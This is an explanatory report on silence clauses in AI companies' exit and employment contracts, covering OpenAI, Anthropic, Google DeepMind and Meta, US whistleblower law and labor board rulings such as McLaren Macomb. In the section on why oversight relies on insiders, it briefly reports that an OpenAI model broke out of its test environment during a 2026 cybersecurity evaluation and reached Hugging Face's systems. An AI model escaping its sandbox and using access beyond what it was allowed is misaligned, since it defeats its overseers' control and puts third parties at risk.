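# Exit Silence Agreements at AI Companies: Whether They Can Be Enforced and What They Do to Safety Transparency

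## What exit silence agreements contain and how the law can defeat them

An exit agreement is a contract that an employer offers to a departing employee. The employer usually gives money or equity (a stake in the company), and the employee gives up the right to sue and often promises to keep quiet about the company. American employers have long used such contracts, mostly in layoffs, under names like "severance agreement" or "separation agreement". They became an AI policy issue in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been pressing departing staff to promise lifelong silence or lose shares they had already earned. Much of the argument since then has been about the fact that some of these promises might well fail in court, but people may keep them anyway.

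### The parts of the contract

The main term of an exit agreement is the release of claims, in which the employee gives up the right to sue over anything that happened up to the day of signing. *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US law against workplace discrimination, includes a sample release in which the payment settles "any and all causes of actions or claims" under federal, state or local employment law. The company is paying mainly for this release. Robin Samuel, an employment lawyer quoted in an article from the human-resources association SHRM, recommends some severance pay for everyone who leaves involuntarily, because a suit by someone in the mailroom can cost as much to defend as one by the chief executive. The release does not itself restrict what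 the employee can say, but the document that offers money for it also contains the silence terms.

A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. Defamation law already gives companies a remedy against damaging falsehoods, so the clause extends their protection to cover true statements and honest opinions, including opinions about publicly available facts. FindLaw, a legal information site, describes these clauses as mutual and notes that they often mention social media explicitly. But Mark Carey, writing on a law firm's blog, has found that in practice every severance agreement has one and that it binds only the employee.

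A confidentiality clause covers non-public information and is better justified than a nondisparagement clause. Rivals and foreign governments want AI companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A law protecting every disclosure by staff would let a company steal such secrets by hiring one person away from a competitor, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. This justification does not apply to nondisparagement, since criticism based on public facts reveals no secrets. Some contracts also make the agreement itself confidential, so the signer may not reveal its terms or even its existence. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a former employee who never criticises the company is content or contractually bound to silence.

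AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in equity. A company typically grants a new employee shares, or units that behave like shares, which "vest" in portions, meaning that the employee earns them over several years of work. Someone who leaves partway through keeps the vested equity and loses the rest. While the company is private, its shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so even a person with millions of dollars in vested shares may need the company's permission to sell them.

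A forfeiture clause puts that wealth, or other pay, at risk. A person can lose it by refusing to sign an exit agreement, or by signing and then breaking a promise in it, even years later. Milder versions put only the new money at risk. For example, a model release from the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2021) makes the severance payment depend on the employee's compliance with the agreement. The wording of the clauses may look much the same, but losing several years' earnings is a much greater threat than losing a few weeks' pay.

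Two further terms, fixed damages and arbitration, deal with disputes. A company that suspects a leak has to prove who leaked and how much it lost as a result, and both can be hard, according to a lawyers' guide on the site Mondaq. To avoid having to prove the loss, drafters use fixed damages, a sum the employee agrees in advance to pay for each breach. American courts generally accept such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and reject it if it is a punishment. An arbitration clause sends the dispute to a private decision-maker whose ruling is final, so the employee usually gives up a jury trial. If an employee defeats a silence term in arbitration, there may be no public ruling for later employees to rely on. The National Law Review advises employees to check who picks the arbitrator, who pays the fees, and whether the contract lets them fix an alleged breach before any penalty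 applies.

### Signing on the first day and on the last

Many people promise silence long before they see an exit agreement. Many staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had to accept a nondisparagement clause to get the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Washington Post*. Exit papers may then repeat the earlier promises or add ones that the earlier contracts lacked, and Samuel recommends that employers do both.

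A contract needs consideration, something of value that each side gives in return for the other's promise. The job itself is usually enough for an agreement signed on the first day, but an employer who wants a signature on the last day has to offer something new. The EEOC, writing about waivers of discrimination claims, defines consideration as something to which the person is not already entitled. An extra lump sum counts, but pay for unused holiday or a pension the employee has already earned does not.

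If an employee already owns her vested shares, a company that offers to let her keep them gives her nothing in exchange for her promise of silence. The company will answer that she never owned them outright, because the equity plan she accepted on joining let the company take them back. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the plan's wording and on state law.

Pressure alone rarely invalidates a signed agreement. The EEOC describes a woman who took ten weeks' severance pay, later sued for discrimination, and argued that she had no real choice because she was supporting her grandchildren. The court held that money troubles and the loss of a job did not amount to duress. Federal law gives workers aged 40 and over at least 21 days to consider a waiver of age-discrimination claims and seven more to revoke it, but this rule doesn't cover other claims or younger researchers. The EEOC adds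 that most people who sign waivers never try to challenge them.

### Four ways a silence term can fail

American law starts from freedom of contract. The Institute for Law & AI explains that competent adults may sign away most of their rights unless the bargain violates an important public policy. A silence term can still fail if a court refuses to enforce it, a statute voids it, an agency punishes the company for offering it, or the company gives it up. A term is unenforceable if a court will not make anyone obey it, though it may still be legal to offer. A term is unlawful to offer if including it in a proposed contract breaks the law, even if nobody signs.

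An invented clause shows what this means for a person deciding whether to speak:

*The Employee will never make any statement, true or false, that could harm the Company's reputation. On any breach, the Employee forfeits all vested units.*

Suppose Ines, a researcher, signed this when she left an AI company. Her vested units are worth a million dollars. She knows that the company released a model after it failed an internal safety test, and she wants to tell someone.

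If Ines's only hope is that a court will refuse to enforce the clause, she has to speak before she knows whether it will. Courts sometimes side with genuine whistleblowers on public policy grounds, but the Institute for Law & AI stresses that the result depends heavily on the court and the facts, so even a good lawyer may be unable to predict it. The forfeiture provision makes her position worse. A company has to ask a judge or an arbitrator for damages, but it can cancel her units itself and leave her to sue for their return.

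If a statute covers Ines's case, she can know in advance whether the clause can be enforced against her. Section 1514A of the federal criminal code, part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, provides that its protections "may not be waived by any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". If Ines were reporting that a listed company had deceived its shareholders, she would be making a protected disclosure, meaning a report that a statute shields from retaliation, and the clause could not stop her. Statutes define such disclosures by who speaks, about what, and to whom. A failed safety test is not in itself a fraud on shareholders, and if no statute of this kind covers her report of one, she can only guess what a court would do.

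Agencies can challenge the wording of an agreement without waiting for anyone to break it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the US securities markets, often charges companies whose confidentiality agreements make no exception for reports to the SEC. In May 2013 the EEOC's Chicago office sued the book distributor Baker & Taylor over its severance agreements, as SHRM reported, a few months after the agency had named overly broad waivers as an enforcement target. The easiest way for a company to comply is to add a carve-out, a sentence stating that the restrictions do not apply to certain speech, such as reports to a government agency. Ines might then receive an amended contract that lets her safely talk to that agency but leaves her no surer than before whether she could publish an essay.

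The company can release a former employee more completely than anyone else can, because a single letter can waive the whole clause and leave her free to speak to anyone. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google has told the *Washington Post* that it does not plan to enforce its nondisparagement clause after DeepMind staff leave, and has begun removing the clause from new contracts without changing the old ones. A statement of current plans is weaker than a signed release, because new managers can change the plans. One company's decision also doesn't bind other companies. Bullock and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* about OpenAI's promise not to enforce its own terms, which left in place the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose them, both for OpenAI and for its competitors.

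A chilling effect is silence that comes from fear of a legal penalty, even one that no court would impose. One DeepMind employee told the *Post*, in words that Wilkins repeats, that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people." That is an anonymous guess at Google's motive. The Institute for Law & AI observes that companies with no wish to stop whistleblowing may also adopt very broad terms out of caution. Ines has the same clause to worry about whatever the motive.

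### Regulators, legislators and the public

Whom a former employee tells may matter as much as what she tells them, and a regulator is the safest choice. No agreement can take away her right to file a discrimination charge with the EEOC or to testify in its investigations, and she does not have to return her severance pay first. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives immunity to someone who discloses trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

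The law on disclosures to legislators is less settled. Section 1514A covers reports to members and committees of Congress as well as to federal agencies. The trade secrets immunity requires disclosures to be made in confidence, so it fits a private briefing much better than a televised hearing. Yet legislatures learn partly through hearings. William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing that he had resigned because he had lost faith in AI developers' ability to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) by themselves. He asked for mandatory transparency and an independent oversight body, neither of which an agency could have provided under its existing powers.

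Disclosures to the press and the public get the least legal protection. Even the AI whistleblower bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would leave disclosures to the media and watchdog groups unprotected, as Bullock and Arnold note. They accept this limit as part of protecting trade secrets. It has a real drawback, because publicity has worked when the law gave former staff little help. OpenAI backed down over its exit terms in the face of press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

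### Why outside oversight leans on insiders

Outside oversight of a company's safety practices, by regulators, legislators, independent evaluators, journalists and the public, relies mostly on information the company provides. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, observes that developers deliberately disclose most of what outsiders know about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or under a legal duty. They do not disclose much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their openness, with an average of about 41 out of 100, against 58 the year before. The researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret, but it is clearer that the average is low. Companies tended to publish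 the results of safety evaluations with little about the methods, and only some let outsiders test a model before release.

Outside evaluators who are given access to a company see more than they can pass on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists material that the AI company Anthropic showed METR, an independent evaluation group, but did not publish. It includes an internal review of the company's own risk report, some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and five passages missing from the report's public version. Such arrangements also show that outsiders can learn a lot without leaks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the redactions hid nothing important to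 its conclusions. But the assessment was a pilot that covered one kind of risk over one month.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that without effective government oversight they were "among the few people" who could hold the companies to account. They were asking for their own freedom to speak, which may be a reason to discount the claim a little, but experience in other industries supports it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that whistleblowing has been particularly effective where companies know much more than outsiders do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) adds that tips from insiders could make other AI regulations more effective by uncovering companies that break them.

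Whistleblower laws developed around reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal, or at least not clearly illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous without breaking any law. California has since narrowed this gap with a statute, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The gap is still wide elsewhere. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body beforehand.

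## The silence terms AI companies have used

OpenAI's exit terms are the best documented in the AI industry, because hundreds of pages of its documents leaked to Vox reporter Kelsey Piper in May 2024. Anthropic has described its milder terms only in outline. The evidence on Google DeepMind is one employment contract that the *Washington Post* reviewed and what staff have told reporters. Meta's terms became public through legal disputes, and most of the people they concern were not AI researchers.

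### OpenAI's exit papers

A line in OpenAI's onboarding papers required anyone who left the company to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their equity, including vested equity. The equity took the form of profit participation units, and many people earned more in units than in salary. Piper wrote that nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought. They had little reason to, since a general release ordinarily waives only legal claims.

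OpenAI's separation letter repeated the condition that departing employees with vested units "are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The release OpenAI supplied was a long contract in which employees not only waived claims but also agreed to arbitration, limits on soliciting and on interfering with the company's business relationships, and lifelong silence. Vox found that employees received only the units they had already earned in return, which raises the problem of consideration. One online commentator, who was not a lawyer, suggested that employees could avoid the extra terms by having their own lawyer draft a bare release and sending that instead.

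*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses. Employees promised to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential", "now and forever". They also promised to make no disparaging or derogatory statement to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The quoted clauses do not exempt true statements. Anyone who broke these promises became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

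Readers of the terms disagreed about how much they prohibited. The post's writers thought the ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships, including those with investors and suppliers, forbade almost anything that might make the company less valuable. That would seriously restrict a former employee who now drafts AI policy. Jacob Hilton, who had signed one of the agreements, replied that the ban was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships, and the writers added a note that they weren't confident he was wrong. Another signer, who now works at METR, had assumed that the nondisparagement clause could not cover true and reasonable criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI would sue over it.

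OpenAI gave people little time to settle such doubts. In two cases that Vox reviewed, they had seven days to sign, although the equity documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned by email that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and said it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

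Most people gave in. After one man turned down the first version and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped writing that it could cancel his units and warned instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales where a private company's staff can turn equity into cash. Exclusion would have left him with wealth on paper that he could not spend. A company that only blocks sales can also truthfully say that it has never taken anyone's units away.

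OpenAI claimed the power to choose who could take part in a tender offer and to cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". It based both claims on the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled its equity. An employee with a week to decide had no way to find out whether a court would have upheld such a forfeiture.

According to Piper's first story, which Willison (2024) excerpted on his blog the day it appeared, someone who signed the agreement and later broke it could also lose their units. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach.

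### Kokotajlo's refusal and the reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign the exit agreement. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined, so his refusal preserved a fairly narrow freedom to give his opinions, draw on public facts and discuss the exit terms themselves.

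Piper published her first story on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Five days after her first story, Piper published documents that made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement with the nondisparagement clause, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. The signatures make it hard to believe that the personnel department set the terms on its own, but they don't prove that Altman's apology was false, because executives sign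 many papers they have not read closely.

OpenAI reversed itself on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. By that account, Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

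A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper counted Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI leader, among the people bound by such clauses, and thought that they probably also included the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. If she was right, some of the people best placed to judge OpenAI, including the heads of a major rival, were still bound not to criticise it after its reversal.

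The letters that former staff received were less uniform than the announcement. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before the company tied equity to the agreements, was released from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation terms but not from the secrecy term. Announcing the release would have revealed the agreement, so this person kept quiet until HR gave permission. Others received an email stating that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covers the secrecy term too, but it only states an intention. The signer at METR pointed out that the original contract required a document signed by both sides for any change, which left the legal force of an email unclear.

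Piper was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the agreements widely. Around half a dozen former employees she had already been in touch with all later told her that the company had released them, and she heard from no one who hadn't been released. She wrote that people who left before 2019 did not reliably get an email but did get a release when they asked for one. OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". This was not a promise never to exclude critics. Whistleblowers later reported the exit terms to the SEC.

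### Anthropic's severance terms

In mid-2024, after OpenAI's reversal, a LessWrong user wrote, citing private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company and never to mention the promise. The user knew of no threat to vested equity. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish confirmed part of this in a public reply. He said the company had included nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never linked them to vested equity. He added that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission.

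McCandlish had written that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and had expressed regret that some earlier agreements were "unclear on this point". One signer objected that the agreement had been clear, since it explicitly forbade any mention of its existence or terms. McCandlish then wrote: "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He added that everyone could now disclose having signed one, but that Anthropic would go on honouring its obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

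Anthropic's promise not to enforce was also narrower than OpenAI's. It covered people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic. A former employee who wanted to criticise the company's lobbying or its treatment of staff would have had to guess whether the promise applied. At least one signer reported that Anthropic later gave a complete release that was not limited to safety concerns.

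Anthropic's terms put only severance pay at stake, which companies usually offer to people they dismiss or lay off. One defender of the company, who ran a startup, had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses. A person who left Anthropic in June 2023 reported receiving no such offer. Most people could afford to refuse those terms, which was not true at OpenAI. The secrecy is harder to excuse as common practice, because it misleads outsiders even if the company paid little for it.

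### Google DeepMind's employment contracts

International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that some London-based DeepMind employees have contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave. Its source is a *Washington Post* report of 3 November 2026, which relied on one employment contract and interviews with two current workers, who feared retaliation and asked not to be named. Kokotajlo could leave OpenAI without making a new promise, though at what looked like a ruinous cost, but DeepMind staff who accepted a nondisparagement clause to get the job have no separate exit agreement to refuse.

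Neither Wilkins nor The A.V. Club mentions any threat to shares or any duty to hide the clause. Staff have been able to discuss it at work. Dozens joined a discussion group about what the clause meant for them, and some compared it to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. International Business Times reported that the dispute gained momentum after Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer, told the BBC about her opposition to Google's military work.

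Google says it does not enforce the clause against employees who leave. It also told the *Post*, in a statement that The A.V. Club repeats, that "we've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts, as it has begun to do in new ones, because executives' assurances leave them unsure what they may say in public.

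The wording of Google's assurance gives them some reason for this. It applies to people who have left, while the protesters still work there and could lose their jobs or prospects over public criticism. Amending old contracts takes some legal work, which may be the only reason Google has not done it. But if Google never intends to use the clause against former employees, it would give up very little by releasing them from it in writing. British whistleblowing law may override the clause for some disclosures anyway.

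### Meta and Elon Musk's companies

Meta has gone further than the other companies in using a silence clause against a former employee. Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, as the company was then called, until it fired her in August 2017. In *Complaint*, the filing that opened her federal lawsuit, Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges that Meta then had her sign a severance agreement banning "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its executives and its employees. She says she had to sign to be reimbursed for more than $300,000 in approved business expenses and to keep health coverage for herself and her two children. If that is right, Meta was partly offering her money it already owed her, much as OpenAI offered people their own vested units.

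Meta did not use the clause for more than seven years. In March 2025, as Wynn-Williams's memoir *Careless People* was about to come out, Meta began an arbitration and asked for an emergency order. The arbitrator granted it without hearing from her. He could not stop the book, because the publishers had never signed the agreement, but he restricted what she could say. Her complaint describes the order as vague and far broader than the clause. She still speaks publicly about artificial intelligence and other policy subjects and says she avoids mentioning Meta or the book, but Meta has sought penalties for nearly every recent appearance.

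Meta is asking for $50,000 for each breach, along with other damages and some of the book's proceeds, according to PPC Land. In March 2026 it asked for a further $1,500 per violation. Meta says the book is full of inaccuracies, and it told Fortune (2026) that Wynn-Williams was using the legal process "to sell books". She was not an AI researcher, and much of this account is her side of a lawsuit. But the dispute shows how a company can use such a clause to act privately and quickly, and to seek money for each remark.

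Wynn-Williams's experience is also a reason to be cautious about assurances like Google's. She says she began to speak after Meta had publicly promised to stop forcing staff to arbitrate sexual harassment claims and to stop making them sign terms that barred them from discussing unlawful conduct at work. Meta still brought its case, and because the promises, as she describes them, covered only some subjects, it may argue that it never gave up its right to enforce its terms on others.

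Meta used silence terms on a larger scale when it laid off thousands of US employees in 2022 and early 2023. It offered extra severance pay and other benefits to those who gave up the right to speak publicly about their employment or its end, KGUN 9 reported. A National Labor Relations Board judge later found the clauses unlawful (Varona, *Meta Separation Deals Were 'Overly Broad,' NLRB Judge Says*, July 2024).

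No exit contract from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to be public, so the nearest evidence comes from his other companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Laid-off Twitter workers feared meager severance deals* (2023) reported that in January 2023 Twitter offered laid-off staff one month's pay if they agreed never to sue and never to speak negatively about the company, its management or Musk. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 the labor board's lawyers accused the rocket company SpaceX of making severance pay depend on illegal confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements. These cases make similar terms at xAI plausible, but they are not evidence of what its researchers have signed.

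| Agreement | When signed | Duration | Penalty | Secrecy about the agreement | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreement | On leaving | Lifelong | Loss of vested units or a bar on selling them; unlimited damages | Yes | Withdrawn in May 2024, except where mutual |
| Anthropic severance agreement | On leaving with severance | Not reported | Severance pay lost by refusing; penalty for breach not reported | Yes, in at least some | Removal began June 2024; safety criticism allowed; mutual agreements continue |
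| Google DeepMind contract (London) | On hiring | Continues after employment | None reported | None reported | New contracts changed, old ones not; Google says it does not enforce against leavers (November 2026) |
| Meta agreement with Wynn-Williams | After dismissal in 2017 | In use after seven years | $50,000 per breach | Not reported | In dispute (June 2026) |
| Meta layoff agreements | On layoff, 2022–23 | Not reported | Extra severance lost by refusing | Confidentiality clause, scope not reported | Labor board judge found the clauses unlawful (July 2024) |
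| xAI | No exit contract known | – | – | – | – |

### Who signed and who kept quiet

A leaked contract is good evidence of what a company asked for, but much weaker evidence of how many people agreed to it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreement, but the estimate is based on a compiled list of former staff, not on a record of signatures. Several people on the list soon reported that they had never signed, and three of them were removed from the post's examples of people now working on safety or policy. One person had left before any equity vested and had never been under such an agreement. When the post appeared, five people had publicly reported being released. This low number was hard to interpret because anyone still bound by the agreement could not safely say so.

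Of the 7,511 people Meta laid off, 7,236 signed, or about 96 percent, according to KGUN 9. They would have lost only extra severance by refusing. OpenAI's staff had far more to lose, so probably few of them refused, but that is an inference from a different workforce in different circumstances.

It is even harder to tell who kept quiet because of a clause. The signer at METR wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected any decision, but that wanting to be known as someone who keeps agreements probably had some effect. The signer thought other things did more to discourage safety criticism of AI companies: confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over collaborators and former colleagues, and researchers' desire to be seen as neutral experts. Hilton said some signers may not have noticed the nondisparagement clause. Both commented after the company had released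 them, and people who felt more constrained might be less willing to do so.

As a partial remedy, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so publicly, so that the others' silence would be more noticeable. This works best if nearly everyone who is free takes part. Piper thought that most would not, and Hilton gave some ordinary reasons: they may not want their names attached to a controversy, or may not wish to criticise a former employer.

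## US labor board rulings on severance agreements

The broadest US ruling against silence clauses was made under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions. Since 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, has treated it as unlawful for employers to offer broad nondisparagement clauses. Workers don't need a union to be covered. Constangy's *No-disparagement, confidentiality provisions in separation agreements violate Section 7, NLRB says* explains that the ruling applies to anyone who counts as an employee under the Act. But the Act excludes many senior staff, and it may not protect warnings about danger to the public. The Board's chief prosecutor has also asked for the ruling to be reversed.

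### Sections 7 and 8(a)(1)

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively, and engage in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Those phrases are the basis of protected concerted activity, which is action employees take together, or on each other's behalf, about their working conditions. Two engineers who compare their severance offers are using this right. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees in using these rights.

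An employer's conduct counts as interference if it would reasonably tend to discourage employees from using their rights. Nobody has to show that the employer meant to silence anyone, or that anyone actually kept quiet. This matters for exit agreements because their effect on any one person is hard to prove.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has up to five members, whom the president appoints. Its General Counsel runs a separate prosecuting office, which investigates charges and decides which to pursue. An agency judge hears the case first, the Board reviews the judge's ruling, and a federal appeals court can then enforce the Board's order or refuse to. The Board cannot start a case itself. Someone has to file a charge, normally within six months of the violation, so the agency cannot act against an agreement that nobody reports to it.

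### McLaren Macomb

The leading case is the NLRB's *McLaren Macomb* (2023), about a hospital in Mount Clemens, Michigan. In March 2020, when pandemic rules stopped elective procedures, the hospital furloughed 11 people who mostly greeted patients and visitors at its surgery center. In June it made the furloughs permanent. It offered each worker money to sign a severance agreement, and all 11 signed. The hospital did not tell their union about the job losses or the agreements.

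The agreement's lifelong nondisparagement clause barred the employees from making statements to the hospital's staff or the general public that "could disparage or harm the image" of the hospital, its affiliates, or their officers, employees and representatives. A confidentiality clause barred them from disclosing the agreement's terms to anyone except a spouse, a legal or tax adviser, or a court or agency that compelled them to. If they broke either clause, the hospital could seek a court order against them and recover its losses and legal fees. The terms were much like those in OpenAI's exit papers, except that the hospital did not threaten to take away anything the employees had already earned.

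The Board's Democratic majority found both clauses unlawful. It held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering an agreement whose terms would restrict Section 7 rights, whether or not the employee signs. The majority reasoned that if the Board had to wait for a signature, employers would have an incentive to put unlawful terms in their offers, and the Board could step in only after an employee had signed and then come forward despite the terms.

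The majority objected to the nondisparagement clause because it was too broad. The clause did not define disparagement, had no end date, and covered any labor issue at the hospital. It would have stopped a former employee from saying publicly that the hospital had broken labor law. The confidentiality clause had a similar defect because it would have stopped a signer from telling others that a term of the agreement was unlawful. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the majority was also concerned about former coworkers, who might need the signer's help in their own disputes.

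The majority relied on an older case, *Clark Distribution Systems* (2001), that illustrates the harm the majority had in mind. An employee had promised in a severance agreement not to assist in the prosecution of claims against the company. When a Board investigator contacted him, he refused to help because he feared losing his severance pay and being sued by the company. The Board later found the promise unlawful, but the investigation had already lost him as a witness.

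The majority in *McLaren Macomb* left room for silence clauses that are "narrowly tailored" but declined to define the phrase. It noted only that earlier decisions had allowed releases in which employees gave up their own claims up to the day of signing. An AI company can therefore still pay a departing employee for a promise not to sue, but it is much less clear how far it can go in paying for the employee's silence.

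### The employers' case

In 2020 a Republican majority on the Board had taken the opposite view in two decisions, *Baylor University Medical Center* and *IGT*. Baylor's agreement barred signers from pursuing or assisting claims against it and required them to keep a wide range of information confidential. IGT, a gaming-technology company, asked signers not to disparage or discredit it. The Board found both offers lawful because nobody had to accept them, the terms applied only after the job had ended, and they did not affect pay or benefits that employees already had. The Board saw no reason to think such an offer would discourage anyone from using their rights without evidence that the employer had unlawfully fired someone or otherwise made the offer coercively.

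This argument is serious because a person who turns down such an offer is no worse off than if the company had never made it, and many people would rather have the money than the freedom to criticise a former employer. LRI Online's *The NLRB Declares War on the Right to Refrain*, from a consultancy that advises employers, adds that Section 7 also protects the right not to take part in concerted activity, and that *McLaren Macomb* ignores this right. Marvin Kaplan, the Board's only Republican at the time, dissented from the decision to overrule the 2020 cases, calling them "sound, pragmatic decisions fully consistent with the Act" (quoted by HR Dive).

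The majority answered that whether an employer violated Section 8(a)(1) had never depended on its motives or record. Other misconduct may make a clause more threatening, but a clause can be threatening without it. The majority added that severance offers are usually take-it-or-leave-it and reach employees when they are especially vulnerable. Its main reply to the argument that employees freely accept these terms was that Section 7 rights do not belong only to the person signing. Former coworkers may need that person as a witness, and the public has an interest in enforcing the law, so one employee cannot sign those rights away for everyone.

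That last point is most convincing for promises not to help an investigation or reveal an unlawful contract, as *Clark Distribution Systems* shows. It is weaker when a person accepts a month's pay to stop complaining about a former employer. The majority didn't need to distinguish these cases because the hospital's clause covered both.

An appeals court has not yet decided whether the Board was right to overrule its 2020 test. In September 2024 the Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024) enforced the Board's order in full without deciding that question. The hospital had broken the law by failing to bargain with the union and by dealing with the employees directly, and employees could reasonably infer that it would use the agreements to interfere with their rights. That made the offers unlawful even under the 2020 test, as Kaplan himself had agreed.

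The court showed some doubt about the Board's approach, noting that the hospital's arguments raised the question of whether judging an agreement by its text alone is consistent with the Act. It added that the circuit no longer defers to the Board's reading of the statute after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. The law firm Fredrikson explained afterwards that the Board's rule remained binding within the agency. But an AI company with no history of labor violations could ask a court to reject the rule, and would have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

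### The rule under a Republican Board

In March 2023 Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's General Counsel, issued a memo, GC 23-05, on what the decision still allowed. According to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?*, under the memo a company could restrict trade secrets and proprietary information for a period of time if it had a legitimate business reason. It could also ban statements that were "maliciously untrue", meaning that the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. On that reading, a nondisparagement clause could prevent almost no honest criticism by an AI researcher. Venable, which advises employers, objects that trade secrets do not stop being secret after a set time, and that Abruzzo borrowed a defamation standard meant for public figures.

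Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today* (2026) reports that Abruzzo's successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025 by issuing GC 25-05, which cited the agency's backlog of cases. The withdrawal left the ruling in place, since a General Counsel's memos do not bind the Board or its judges. The Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because it had too few members. According to Axley's *Will the New NLRB Sever from Severance Agreement Precedents on Gag Clauses?* (2026), the Senate filled two seats in December. This gave Republicans a two-to-one majority.

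That Board nevertheless applied *McLaren Macomb* in *Prime Communications, LP* (April 2026). Spencer Smith, a financial operations analyst at a telecommunications retailer in Texas, received $5,000 in 2019 for signing an agreement that the company wrote to be "as broad as possible". It banned negative remarks about the company, "whether true or untrue", and barred Smith from contacting any of the company's employees or revealing that the agreement existed. Three other employees had signed similar agreements, with a penalty of $5,000 for each breach. The company argued that the agreement had not limited Smith because he had contacted former colleagues anyway. The judge replied that proof of actual coercion was unnecessary.

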